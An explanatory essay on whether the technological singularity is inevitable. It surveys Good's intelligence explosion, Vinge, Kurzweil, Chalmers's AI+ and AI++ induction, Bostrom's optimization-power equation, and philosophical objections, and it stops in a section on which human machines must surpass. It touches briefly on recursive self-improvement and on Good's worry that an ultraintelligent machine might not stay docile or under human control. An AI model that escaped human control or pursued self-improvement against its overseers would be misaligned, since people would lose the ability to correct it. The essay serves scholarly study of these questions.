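# Is the technological singularity inevitable, and what would it mean for machines to surpass humans?

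## What people mean by the singularity, and what "inevitable" adds

The technological singularity is a predicted break in history caused by machines surpassing human intelligence. In most versions, the machines then take over designing better machines, progress becomes faster than anything people have lived through, and forecasts based on human history stop being useful. Computer scientists, philosophers, economists and science-fiction writers have argued about the idea since the mid-twentieth century. They disagree about whether the singularity will happen and, to a surprising degree, about what it would be.

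Almost every account of the singularity uses two terms, recursive self-improvement and superintelligence. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system improves AI systems, which then make the next round of improvements. The system need not rewrite its own code. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates loops that run through software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop is the quickest, since training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as AI that far exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers suggests that a superintelligence would be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Both definitions assume that one can compare very different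 minds on a common scale, and Chalmers grants that someone might reject that assumption.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" first appeared in this sense in an obituary, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his fellow mathematician about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. His single sentence on the subject does not mention intelligent machines or explain why acceleration should end in a break.

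Seven years later, the statistician I. J. Good supplied a reason in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The passage that made it famous, which Chalmers quotes, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". An intelligence explosion is a series of machine generations, each designing a more intelligent successor, that ends far above human level.

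Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, tied the word "singularity" to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and published a short piece about it in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction excerpts in its *Singularity* entry. Vinge compared the arrival of such intelligence to the centre of a black hole, where our understanding fails. He also complained that anyone who set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war along the way, to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible. In a 2001 interview in the same entry, he distinguished his idea from von Neumann's. Both men expected a future that nobody could know in advance, but for Vinge the fundamental reason was that technology would create something smarter than people.

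Ten years after the *Omni* piece, Vinge (1993) spread the idea with a longer essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, computer interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

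The inventor Ray Kurzweil then popularized the singularity with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He predicted it for around 2045 and called it a "rupture in the fabric of human history". *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012), a collection of essays for and against the idea, quotes that phrase in its opening chapter. Kurzweil argues from long-run trends, above all in how many computations per second a fixed sum of money buys, and from what he calls the law of accelerating returns.

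### Three ideas under one name

By 2007, people were using the word "singularity" in several senses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, complained about this in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that year and sorted the accounts into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

*Accelerating change* is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that technological progress speeds up further progress, so people who expect the coming decades to bring about as much change as the past ones will underestimate it. In the strong version, progress follows curves so smooth that one can predict from them when a given technology, including AI, will arrive.

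Vinge's school is the *event horizon*, named after the boundary around a black hole, which no signal from inside can cross. It holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future becomes different in kind. Its strong claim is that the future after a superhuman intelligence arrives is absolutely unpredictable, because only someone equally intelligent could know what it would do. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the chess computer, whose moves only an equally strong player could foresee. But the example also shows that the strong claim overreaches, since a weak player who cannot predict Deep Blue's moves can still predict with some confidence that it will win.

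The *intelligence explosion* is Good's idea, which Yudkowsky shares. It holds that intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process reaches superintelligence before physical limits stop it.

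The three core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, through the arrival of superhuman AI and on to 2099. Under the strong horizon claim, nobody can forecast that period, and a chain reaction would produce far faster progress than the forecast shows. Evidence for one school is therefore not necessarily evidence for another. Fifty years of steady improvement in chips is good evidence for accelerating change, but weak evidence about whether AI systems can do the work of AI researchers. Similarly, whether the technology executives who announced in 2026 that the singularity had begun were right depends on which singularity they meant.

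Chalmers divides the meanings slightly differently, into three senses. The loose sense is rapid change with unpredictable results. In the very strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. Between them is the core sense, which is Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not it goes to infinity. Most of the philosophical argument since has been about the core sense.

### A quantity, its growth, and a break

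The accounts differ, but Eden and colleagues found two notions in all of them, acceleration and discontinuity, and proposed that a hypothesis counts as a singularity hypothesis exactly when it has both. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) follows them but lists the accelerating quantity separately, which gives three parts: the quantity, a claim that its growth accelerates, and a claim that this growth leads to a break in human history.

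Writers have defined the singularity by the growth of very different quantities. Good used intelligence, and others have used economic output or the rate at which energy flows through a given mass. The American historian Henry Adams suggested coal consumption in a 1904 essay, and by 1909 he had formulas that put the break at about 2025. Eden and colleagues note how close this is to modern predictions, but it is hard to see how coal consumption could bear on machine intelligence, and similar dates derived from unrelated quantities do not confirm each other.

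A critic can accept some of these parts and reject others. Eric Chaisson, a physicist who wrote for the same collection, agrees that change is accelerating and may produce something beyond present human intelligence. But he denies the break, because he thinks the step would matter no more on a cosmic scale than earlier jumps in complexity. Thorstad accepts the quantity for the sake of argument but disputes the growth.

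Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, later made superintelligence an explicit third condition, explaining that the earlier definition had assumed it. He also warned that the word "singularity" covers two different futures, one in which artificial minds overtake people and another in which people merge with their technology and become superhuman themselves. Two of Vinge's four routes, the interfaces and the biology, lead to the second future, but the dispute over machines that surpass humans concerns the first.

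### Two growth curves

"Accelerating" can also mean more than one thing. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) illustrates this with two functions of time, 2^t and 1/(1 − t).

The function 2^t grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time of one unit. It becomes enormous, but its value and slope are finite at every date. The function 1/(1 − t) grows hyperbolically, which means its doubling time shrinks. It starts at 1 when t = 0 and reaches 2 at t = 1/2, 4 at t = 3/4 and 8 at t = 7/8. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … adds up to 1, infinitely many doublings fit into one unit of time. At t = 1 the denominator is zero, so the function has no value. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and 2^t has none.

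| t | 2^t | 1/(1 − t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.68 | 4 |
| 0.875 | 1.83 | 8 |
| 0.999 | 2.00 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2 | no value |

Exponential growth and the growth of 1/(1 − t) differ in the strength of their feedback. In exponential growth, a quantity x grows at a rate proportional to x, so when x is twice as large it grows twice as fast. If x = 1/(1 − t), the rate equals x², so when x is twice as large it grows four times as fast.

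Chalmers describes a process of the second kind, which he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are computers of human ability. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the infinite series would finish within four years. Chalmers adds that physics rules out the final part of the series. Speed and intelligence might still go far beyond the human range before they reached a limit, which would be enough for a singularity in his core sense.

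Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty. In a hyperbolic model from Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18. A hyperbolic model can fit past data and still predict the future badly. Thorstad's example is a 1960 model of world population, which had grown at an accelerating rate for much of the century. Continued hyperbolic growth would have made the population infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and demographers now expect the total to level off.

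Walsh notes that many proponents argue only for exponential growth, which is not a singularity in the mathematical sense. His second quibble is that the shape of the curve depends on the scale, since exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. I would rank this quibble as the more serious one if intelligence has no natural unit.

 

### Possible, likely, unless prevented, inevitable

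Writers on the singularity shift between four claims of very different strength: that it is possible, meaning nothing in logic or physics rules it out; that it is likely; that it will happen unless something prevents it; and that it is inevitable.

Few people in the debate deny the weakest claim, that a singularity is possible. Thorstad says his objections do not show that the singularity is physically impossible. He places the burden of proof on its advocates and thinks they have not met it. For some purposes, possibility is enough. In the blog post *The Singularity* (2012), the legal philosopher John Danaher says that a 10 percent chance of an intelligence explosion would justify serious work on its consequences.

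Many proponents, when they set the argument out carefully, defend the claim that the singularity is likely, not that it is inevitable. Eden and colleagues reconstruct the argument from acceleration as follows: technological progress has long been accelerating, there are good reasons to expect several more decades of acceleration, and if it continues it will transform bodies, minds and societies, so the transformation is likely. These premises cannot support a stronger conclusion. Certainty would require treating the acceleration as a law without exceptions, a reading that Kurzweil invites when he writes of a "law of accelerating returns". But a regularity in past technology is weaker than a law of nature, and the population curve was also a regularity that did not last.

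Chalmers makes the third claim, that there will be superintelligence "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using an ability they have to create more intelligent ones, such as a disaster, a lack of motivation or a deliberate ban. He does not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make the claim nearly trivial. Chalmers is wrong if the loop stops because each improvement is harder to find than the last, but not if it stops because a nuclear war destroys the laboratories. The conditional claim also does not imply that a singularity is likely, so someone who expects such a war can accept it in full.

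Good's "unquestionably" is also conditional, though people often read it as a prophecy. He applied the word to the step from the first ultraintelligent machine to the explosion. He was more cautious about the machine itself, and in a passage that Vinge quotes, he said only that it was more likely than not to be built within the twentieth century.

Vinge explicitly asserts inevitability, writing that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argues from competition: every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that banning it merely lets somebody else get there first. He thinks progress would continue even if every government understood the danger and feared it. "Inevitable" therefore adds a political claim to Chalmers's, that no defeater will turn up, or at least none that people choose. Evidence about algorithms or returns to research could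 not establish this. Vinge's claim is still conditional, because he allows that the hardware of the brain may be far more powerful than most researchers believed, in which case the curves would level off and no runaway would come. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a 2007 talk he gave called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

"Inevitable" can mean either unavoidable or certain. Danaher, borrowing from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, takes it to mean unavoidable, and applies it to the creation of a superhuman AI with goals opposed to human ones. An unavoidable outcome need not be certain. Once a coin is in the air, nobody watching can change how it lands, but neither side is certain to come up. Similarly, people might have no power to prevent the singularity, and it might still not happen because the technology falls short. People might also be able to stop it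 but be nearly certain not to. Vinge's argument from competition fits this second case rather well, since every step in it is something that people choose to do.

The answer can also differ by event. In 2016 Walsh expected machines of superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years but thought a runaway improbable. He writes that it is "far from inevitable" that people are clever enough to build a machine that could start one, and that proponents who take this for granted assume what they set out to prove. He infers that AI may change society less dramatically than either optimists or pessimists predict. Danaher is less reassured because he thinks many of the good and bad consequences people attach to a runaway would follow from machines somewhat above human level, even if those machines never built anything better than themselves.

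## The case that machines will surpass humans and then run away

Good worked for more than a decade towards his 1965 argument that machines above human level would build better ones. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, a book chapter on Kurzweil and his forerunners, Good suggested in a 1951 book review that a machine would probably go from intellectual inferior to superior once it could do its own programming. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) already described an intelligence explosion, in which people would use a good enough machine to design a better one and would end up handing all the problems of science and technology to machines. In 1962 he estimated that a computer able to design a better computer would probably exist by 1978 and cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

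He was wrong about 1978, but the inference does not depend on the date. With one step that Chalmers makes explicit, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far outdoes every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any person can.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it is one of the machines that people can design.
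5. So it can design a machine better than itself.
6. The same reasoning applies to that machine, and to the next one.

Steps 1 to 5 are nearly a proof. Their weak point is the phrase "any person", because teams design computers. A machine could be a better designer than every individual engineer and still be worse than the company that employs them all. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal symposium on Chalmers's paper, Awret (2012) reports that the economist Robin Hanson would measure what groups achieve together instead of the intelligence of single systems. Proponents can reply that machines are easy to copy. Chalmers notes that Solomonoff discussed a rapidly growing population of artificial AI researchers, and ten thousand copies of an engineer better than any human would make a very capable design team.

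Step 6 is harder to defend. Good's definition guarantees only that the first machine is a better designer than the people who built it. To repeat the reasoning, one has to assume that the second machine is also a better designer than the first. Even then, the improvements might shrink. Suppose the first adds 10 percent, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but the series never gets more than about 21 percent above its starting point. So an explosion also depends on the size of the steps, and Good's famous passage has no premise about that, though Chalmers tried to supply one.

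### From AI to AI+ to AI++

Chalmers uses three labels. AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is his label for superintelligence, far above that again. His argument is:

1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. Therefore, AI++ will exist before too long.

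Every line of the argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters". "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is slow by the standards of the field. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half. He thought the main bottleneck was finding the right algorithms, so he gave little weight to forecasts based on hardware trends.

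He has two arguments that people will build AI. One starts from brain emulation, which means simulating a brain's internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce the behavior it produces. The brain appears to be a machine in the same sense as the heart or the liver, with parts that behave and interact according to laws. In principle, one can simulate any such system as closely as one likes by simulating its physics. A good emulation of a human brain would then behave roughly as a human does, which is enough to count as AI.

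Arkady Plotnitsky, a cultural theorist who contributed to the symposium, objects that the brain may be too complex for anyone to emulate soon. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers allows the rest of this century for simulating individual cells, their connections and how those connections change. He allows another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall architecture, and a third century for the body and its surroundings. He admits these are rough guesses. Given that much time, the premise is hard to reject unless one thinks emulation is impossible in principle, but it implies nothing about the next few decades.

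The other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically and without foresight, so designers with foresight ought to be able to do it much faster. But our own existence tells us little about how hard the task was, because even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, the inhabitants of that planet would find that it had evolved there. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this objection for the symposium. They looked at cases where intelligence evolved separately, such as the octopus, and Awret reports their conclusion that human-level intelligence is not exceedingly improbable on an Earth-like planet. Chalmers found their discussion sympathetic but was worried enough to give evolution a secondary role and rest the premise mainly on emulation.

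Neither argument predicts how AI will arrive, but the step from AI to AI+ depends on the method used. Chalmers bases that step on an *extendible method*, a way of producing intelligence that people can easily improve to get more intelligence. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence all the time, but it is not obviously extendible. Chalmers points out that getting better at reproduction does not make the babies geniuses. Brain emulation is not obviously extendible either, because beyond a certain point, copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy more intelligent. Machine learning, artificial evolution and direct programming do look extendible. For example, someone who has produced an AI by machine learning can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer, and Chalmers expects AI+ to result.

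His best argument that AI is possible thus relies on emulation, the method least suited to the next step. He addresses this slight mismatch by suggesting that emulated brains, running fast or in large numbers, would help people find an extendible method. This suggestion has become less important since 2010, because the leading AI systems are neural networks that learn from data. Good guessed as much in the abstract of his 1965 paper, where he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

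One could resist the step to AI+ by arguing that humans are already as intelligent as anything can be, or that human engineers can build machines as intelligent as themselves but no more so. Chalmers grants that both are possible but finds neither very plausible. It would be odd if evolution had stopped exactly at the upper limit of intelligence. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit, but the step from AI to AI+ is short and needs only a small extension.

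### Where the proportionality thesis enters

The long step is from AI+ to AI++, and here Chalmers rebuilds Good's argument as a mathematical induction. Call the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator, human or machine, AI₀. Let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. AI₂ is then a system that AI₁ creates and that is at least δ more intelligent than AI₁, AI₃ stands in the same relation to AI₂, and so on. Suppose the series has reached some system AIₙ. The induction gets to the next one like this:

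1. AIₙ is at least δ more intelligent than its creator, AIₙ₋₁. This is true by definition.
2. Because of that difference, AIₙ can create a system at least δ more intelligent than anything AIₙ₋₁ can create.
3. AIₙ is itself something that AIₙ₋₁ can create. So AIₙ can create a system at least δ more intelligent than itself.
4. Absent defeaters, a system does what it is able to do. So AIₙ₊₁ will exist.

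Only step 2 makes a substantive claim about intelligence, since the rest of the argument is definition or logic. Step 2 rests on the *proportionality thesis*, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases will reach a limit, as the series with the 21 percent ceiling does. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series, since every increase has to be at least δ. He is right, but the increases could still shrink in reality, and if they do, step 2 is false.

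The thesis only has to hold for long enough to reach AI++. Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio and counting a system as AI++ once it has, say, a hundred times human intelligence. That would take 49 generations if each is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, 12 at 50 percent, and 7 if intelligence doubles each time. The thesis also only has to hold for one family of designs, provided people can build the first member. That first machine could even be less intelligent than humans if it were good enough at improving itself. Chalmers's example is the Gödel machine, a self-rewriting program that the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003, though nobody had implemented one when Chalmers wrote.

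All these percentages depend on the scale used, and as with Walsh's growth curves, switching to a logarithmic scale can change the answer. Chalmers therefore restricts the argument to measures that agree well enough with ordinary judgements about who is more intelligent than whom. He also offers a version that replaces the word "intelligence" with particular abilities.

Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis is a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. Their design abilities differed only slightly on the scale that runs from mice to superintelligences, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Chalmers infers that a 10 percent gain in the relevant abilities would lead to breakthroughs that improve the next generation by more than 10 percent. One of Thorstad's objections is that a single example from the beginning of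 computing is weak evidence about a long run of improvements. Chalmers also responds to the worry that designers will get stuck on a design that no small change can improve. He argues that they can notice a promising design of a quite different kind and jump to it. This makes a dead end less likely, but it doesn't show that the gains would stay as large.

A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks, in Berkeley, offered a parody that tests the reasoning well. Suppose a superteacher is a teacher whom we have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Teachers can teach other teachers, so a superteacher could teach even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, which nobody expects. Chalmers identifies two places where the parody may fail. We may be unable to produce a superteacher, and a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at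 teaching, particularly as pupils reach the limits of the human brain. A defender of Good has to argue that AI design differs from teaching on both counts. The brain's limits are easy to address because engineers can enlarge a machine but not a pupil's brain, though this removes only one cause of diminishing returns.

Chalmers thinks the prospects for a full singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and in 2012 he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it. Awret's summary suggests that at least one of them, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, came close. Aleksander argued that a machine able to design machines as well as people do is much harder to build than Chalmers imagines, and that more intelligence may yield diminishing returns in design ability.

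### The speed explosion

The induction doesn't specify how long each generation takes. It would still reach AI++ if each one took a century, but that would be too slow to count as an explosion. Chalmers bases his claim that AI++ will arrive "soon after" partly on the speed of hardware. The extreme case is the speed explosion, Solomonoff's series of ever faster designers.

Each doubling takes two years of work as the designers experience time, and so half as much calendar time as the one before:

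| Doubling | Calendar time it takes | Time since the start | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 times |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 years | 4 times |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 years | 8 times |
| 4th | 3 months | 3.75 years | 16 times |
| 11th | 17 hours | just under 4 years | 2,048 times |
| 21st | 1 minute | just under 4 years | 2.1 million times |

After n doublings the elapsed time is 4 − 4/2ⁿ years, which approaches but never reaches four years. If each generation is also 10 percent more intelligent than the last, ten generations produce a system about 2.6 times as intelligent as the first and 1,024 times as fast. On these assumptions, intelligence and speed both exceed any finite limit within the four years.

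The last part is physically impossible. For the 41st doubling, the machines would have to complete a two-year design project and build the result in 57 millionths of a second, the time light takes to travel about 17 kilometres. Chalmers argues more generally that relativity and quantum mechanics limit how fast anything can compute, and that under classical physics a finite supply of energy would also limit it.

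The conclusion holds as long as the limits are far above human level, and Chalmers sees no reason to think human brains are anywhere near them. Even if the process stalled after the tenth doubling, the designers would be about a thousand times faster than they were at the start. The initial assumption that two years of design work are always enough to double the speed is weaker. The table's figures depend on later doublings being no harder than earlier ones and on every part of the process, including chip factories, speeding up along with the designers.

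The speed explosion and the intelligence explosion are logically independent. Chalmers stipulates that a machine that merely runs faster is not more intelligent, but in his 2012 reply he falls back on speed in case better algorithms run out. He imagines a being that could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. A team of the same size would have to think about 158 million times as fast to do this, which takes between 27 and 28 doublings of speed. He says such a being would be at least as far beyond us as a human is beyond a dog. It would not strictly count as AI++ under his 2010 definitions, but that would matter little to most people dealing with it.

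### Bostrom's equation

Chalmers counts generations, but AI developers improve their systems continually, and much of the later debate has been about rates. The equation most people start from is in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

dI/dt = O / R

I is a system's intelligence, and dI/dt is how fast it is rising. O is *optimization power*, the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. R is *recalcitrance*, the amount of that effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. This definition of R makes the equation true by definition, much as speed is distance over time. Bostrom's case therefore depends on his claims about how O and R will change.

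Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, points out that Bostrom gives no units for any of the three quantities, so nobody can put measurements into the equation. It can still show what an explosion would require. In the simplest case, the system does all the work of improving itself, and its effort is proportional to its intelligence. If units are chosen so that O = I, and I starts at 1, the result depends entirely on how recalcitrance changes as the system becomes more intelligent.

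| Recalcitrance | Rate of growth, dI/dt | Intelligence at time t | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| falls as intelligence rises, R = 1/I | I² | 1/(1 − t) | 0.999 |
| stays constant, R = 1 | I | e^t | 6.9 |
| rises with the square root of intelligence, R = √I | √I | (1 + t/2)² | 61 |
| rises in proportion to intelligence, R = I | 1 | 1 + t | 999 |

All four rows involve recursive self-improvement, but intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date only in the top one. In the bottom row, improvements become harder at exactly the same pace as the system becomes more able, so intelligence rises in a straight line. Benthall works out the constant and proportional cases in a version that includes outside help, and also finds exponential growth in the first and linear growth in the second. Rising effort therefore produces an explosion only if recalcitrance falls, stays level, or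 at worst rises much more slowly than effort.

Bostrom argues that effort (O) will rise and that recalcitrance (R) will stay low or drop. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarizes his reasons. Effort will rise because a human-level AI will attract interest and money. It will rise even faster after the *crossover*, the point beyond which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own actions. Recalcitrance could be low because one last insight might make a large collection of existing parts suddenly work. A machine that can read might absorb everything people have written. A project with a working program could also buy ten or a hundred times as much hardware. Bostrom concludes that going from human level to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, though he does not exclude decades.

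The crossover is further away than it sounds. In the guide's hypothetical example, Google makes web searches 10 percent faster, and its staff spend 0.5 percent of their working hours searching. The improvement saves them 0.05 percent of their time, so the next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. This is recursive self-improvement in a sense, but it has almost no effect. The feedback becomes noticeable only when a product does a large part of the work of creating its next version.

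The guide lays out Bostrom's case in ten steps but does not accept it. The most doubtful step seems to be the claim that a high ratio of effort to recalcitrance before the crossover will either produce explosive growth by itself or bring the crossover close. Many technologies attract great interest and money, yet none of them comes to contribute as much to its own improvement as the rest of the world does. On recalcitrance, a commenter on the guide makes the good point that developers would already have used cheap hardware and readable text to get a machine to human level, so these gains would not still be available at that point. This is roughly what happened with the text, since language models learned from much of the internet while they were still well below human level in most respects. Thorstad likewise thinks that several of Bostrom's scenarios are plausible accounts of ordinary progress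 but cannot support an explosion.

Benthall exaggerates a little in writing that Bostrom does not mention rising recalcitrance. Bostrom expects diminishing returns from better diets, from drugs that improve thinking, and eventually from work on emulated brains. But he does not estimate how fast recalcitrance rises for AI, and the table shows how much depends on that rate. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats Good's thesis similarly, as a question about how fast a system's intelligence grows when the system uses it to become more intelligent.

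### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil also expects machines to redesign themselves, but his main argument starts from a trend. One could accept that argument without an opinion on the proportionality thesis.

Ray Kurzweil argues that technological progress is exponential because people use each generation of tools to make the next, a pattern he calls the law of accelerating returns. Pottery furnaces made smelting possible, smelting led to metal tools, and engineers now design computers on computers. He regards Moore's law as one instance of this pattern, which he traces back through biological evolution to the first self-replicating molecules. He estimates that the twenty-first century will see roughly 20,000 years' worth of progress at the old pace. He expects AI to do everything a human can do by 2029, and he predicts that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective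 intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

Kurzweil's evidence includes lists of milestones that fall closer and closer together. It took five thousand years to get from the horse-drawn cart to the car and less than a century to get from the car to the Moon. The telegraph came at least two thousand years after the homing pigeon, but the internet began only about 130 years after the telegraph. To answer the charge that he had picked convenient events, Kurzweil gathered milestones from fifteen sources and found the same pattern.

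*Machines of Loving Grace* notes that Kurzweil's chart of the milestones from these fifteen lists shows a countdown to the present on a logarithmic scale, not an exponential trend. A list of events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago forms a straight line on logarithmic axes, and the gaps between events shrink towards zero at the moment somebody draws up the list. A historian in 1900 who remembered recent inventions better than ancient ones would have produced the same line, pointing at 1900. If all fifteen sources shared that habit, their agreement is evidence of how people write history and only weak evidence about the pace of change.

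Measured trends such as Moore's law do not have this problem, because nobody selects the data points from memory. But forecasting intelligence from the price of computing requires an extra premise connecting the two, and Chalmers doubted that kind of premise when he called software the bottleneck. Kurzweil makes the connection with Good's loop, writing that once a computer reaches human level, it will "necessarily soar past it". His argument therefore depends on the proportionality thesis.

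His record as a forecaster is mixed. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000, and one did in 1997. But in 2009 he said that by 2024 technology could return him to a biological age of forty, and it could not. In 2010 he put his own accuracy at 86 percent, though some independent estimates are much lower.

Hanson also relies on trends. Awret reports that Hanson accepts all of Chalmers's premises but thinks the case that human-level AI is near rests more on the record of exponential economic growth than on Good's loop. The physicist Frank Tipler made the symposium's most literal claim of inevitability, arguing that the laws of nature require a singularity. He holds that the universe must end in collapse, that a collapse consistent with the second law of thermodynamics needs intelligent guidance, and that carbon-based life could not survive long enough to provide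 it. Chalmers expects most physicists to question several of these steps. He adds that even if they all held, they would show only that some non-carbon intelligence must exist near the end of time, and it might be no more intelligent than a human.

### Objections that machines cannot think

Several philosophers reject the argument's first premise and hold that no machine will ever be as intelligent as a person. J. R. Lucas based his 1961 argument on Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. He thought that people can see the truth of such statements and are therefore more than machines. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain depends on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Hubert Dreyfus argued that human skill does not consist in following rules for manipulating symbols. Thorstad lists Landgrebe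 and Smith (2022), along with Lucas and Dreyfus, among those who doubt that artificial systems will acquire any meaningful degree of general intelligence.

Chalmers thinks these arguments fail, but his reply does not depend on that. The case for a singularity does not require AI to be an ordinary computer program. If the brain uses special quantum processes, engineers might build another physical system that uses them. If the brain works without symbolic rules, a machine might too. Dreyfus originally aimed his argument at programs that follow rules a programmer wrote down, and neural networks do not work that way.

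The philosopher and computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord gave the symposium a more formal version. He argued that machines belong to the class of systems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can imitate, and that no such system can create one that computes more than a Turing machine does. He concluded that ordinary AI can never lead to AI++. Chalmers answers that intelligence is different from computational class. If animals and people fall within the Turing class, that class already includes everything from mice to Einstein, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think that Einstein was near the top.

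Other critics said that AI would lack something essential. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield said it was understanding, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen a body in an environment, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn culture. Chalmers answers that researchers can add what is missing by giving an AI a robot body and the company of other intelligent systems, or by simulating a brain's surroundings along with the brain. This may take more resources, but it doesn't change the argument.

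John Searle and Ned Block raise a different doubt. They accept that a machine might behave exactly as a person does, but deny that this would give it a mind, since there might be no understanding or consciousness behind the behaviour. Chalmers disagrees with them about minds, but he avoids the dispute in his argument about the singularity by defining intelligence as behaviour and dispositions to behave, judged by a system's outputs. A machine that designs better chips than any engineer has the same effect on the world whether or not it is conscious. With this definition, the argument cannot support the claim, which some singularity enthusiasts also make, that our successors will be greater minds than ours. But the definition seems right for the question of whether machines will outdesign people and then each other.

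The remaining view is that a non-physical mind intervenes in the brain and changes what people do, in ways no machine could copy. If that is true, human-level AI may be impossible. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this one, though he does not consider the matter entirely settled.

### What follows if the premises are true

Chalmers claims only that if every premise holds, AI++ will exist within centuries unless some defeater intervenes. This conclusion allows decades between one level and the next. Bostrom's faster scenarios, which take minutes or months, require further assumptions about effort and recalcitrance. The conclusion also leaves open whether the outcome would be beneficial. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them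 how to keep it under control, but the induction does not guarantee docility.

The conclusion can also be much less certain than any of the premises. Someone who is 80 percent confident in each of three premises (that there will be AI, that AI would lead to AI+, and that AI+ would lead to AI++) should give the whole chain a probability of about 51 percent, before accounting for defeaters. Chalmers considers his own case prima facie, and the proportionality thesis the most doubtful part of the reasoning about what machines could do.

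## The case that "surpassing humans" has no clear meaning

Good's loop and Chalmers's induction both depend on ranking minds by intelligence. The first machine has to be more intelligent than a person, each later machine has to be more intelligent than the one that designed it, and after enough rounds the result has to be far more intelligent than anyone. Some critics object to the ranking itself. They ask which human a machine would have to beat, at what and by how much, and doubt that proponents have usable answers.

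### Which human?

People differ widely in intelligence, so "human level" covers a range. Walsh places humans on a spectrum that starts with the cockroach and the mouse, and says a probability distribution would describe us better than a single point. He asks whether a machine must pass the average person or the smartest human ever before the runaway starts. He is responding to Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 that human-level AI leads quickly to greater-than-human AI, with probably only a brief period of rough parity.

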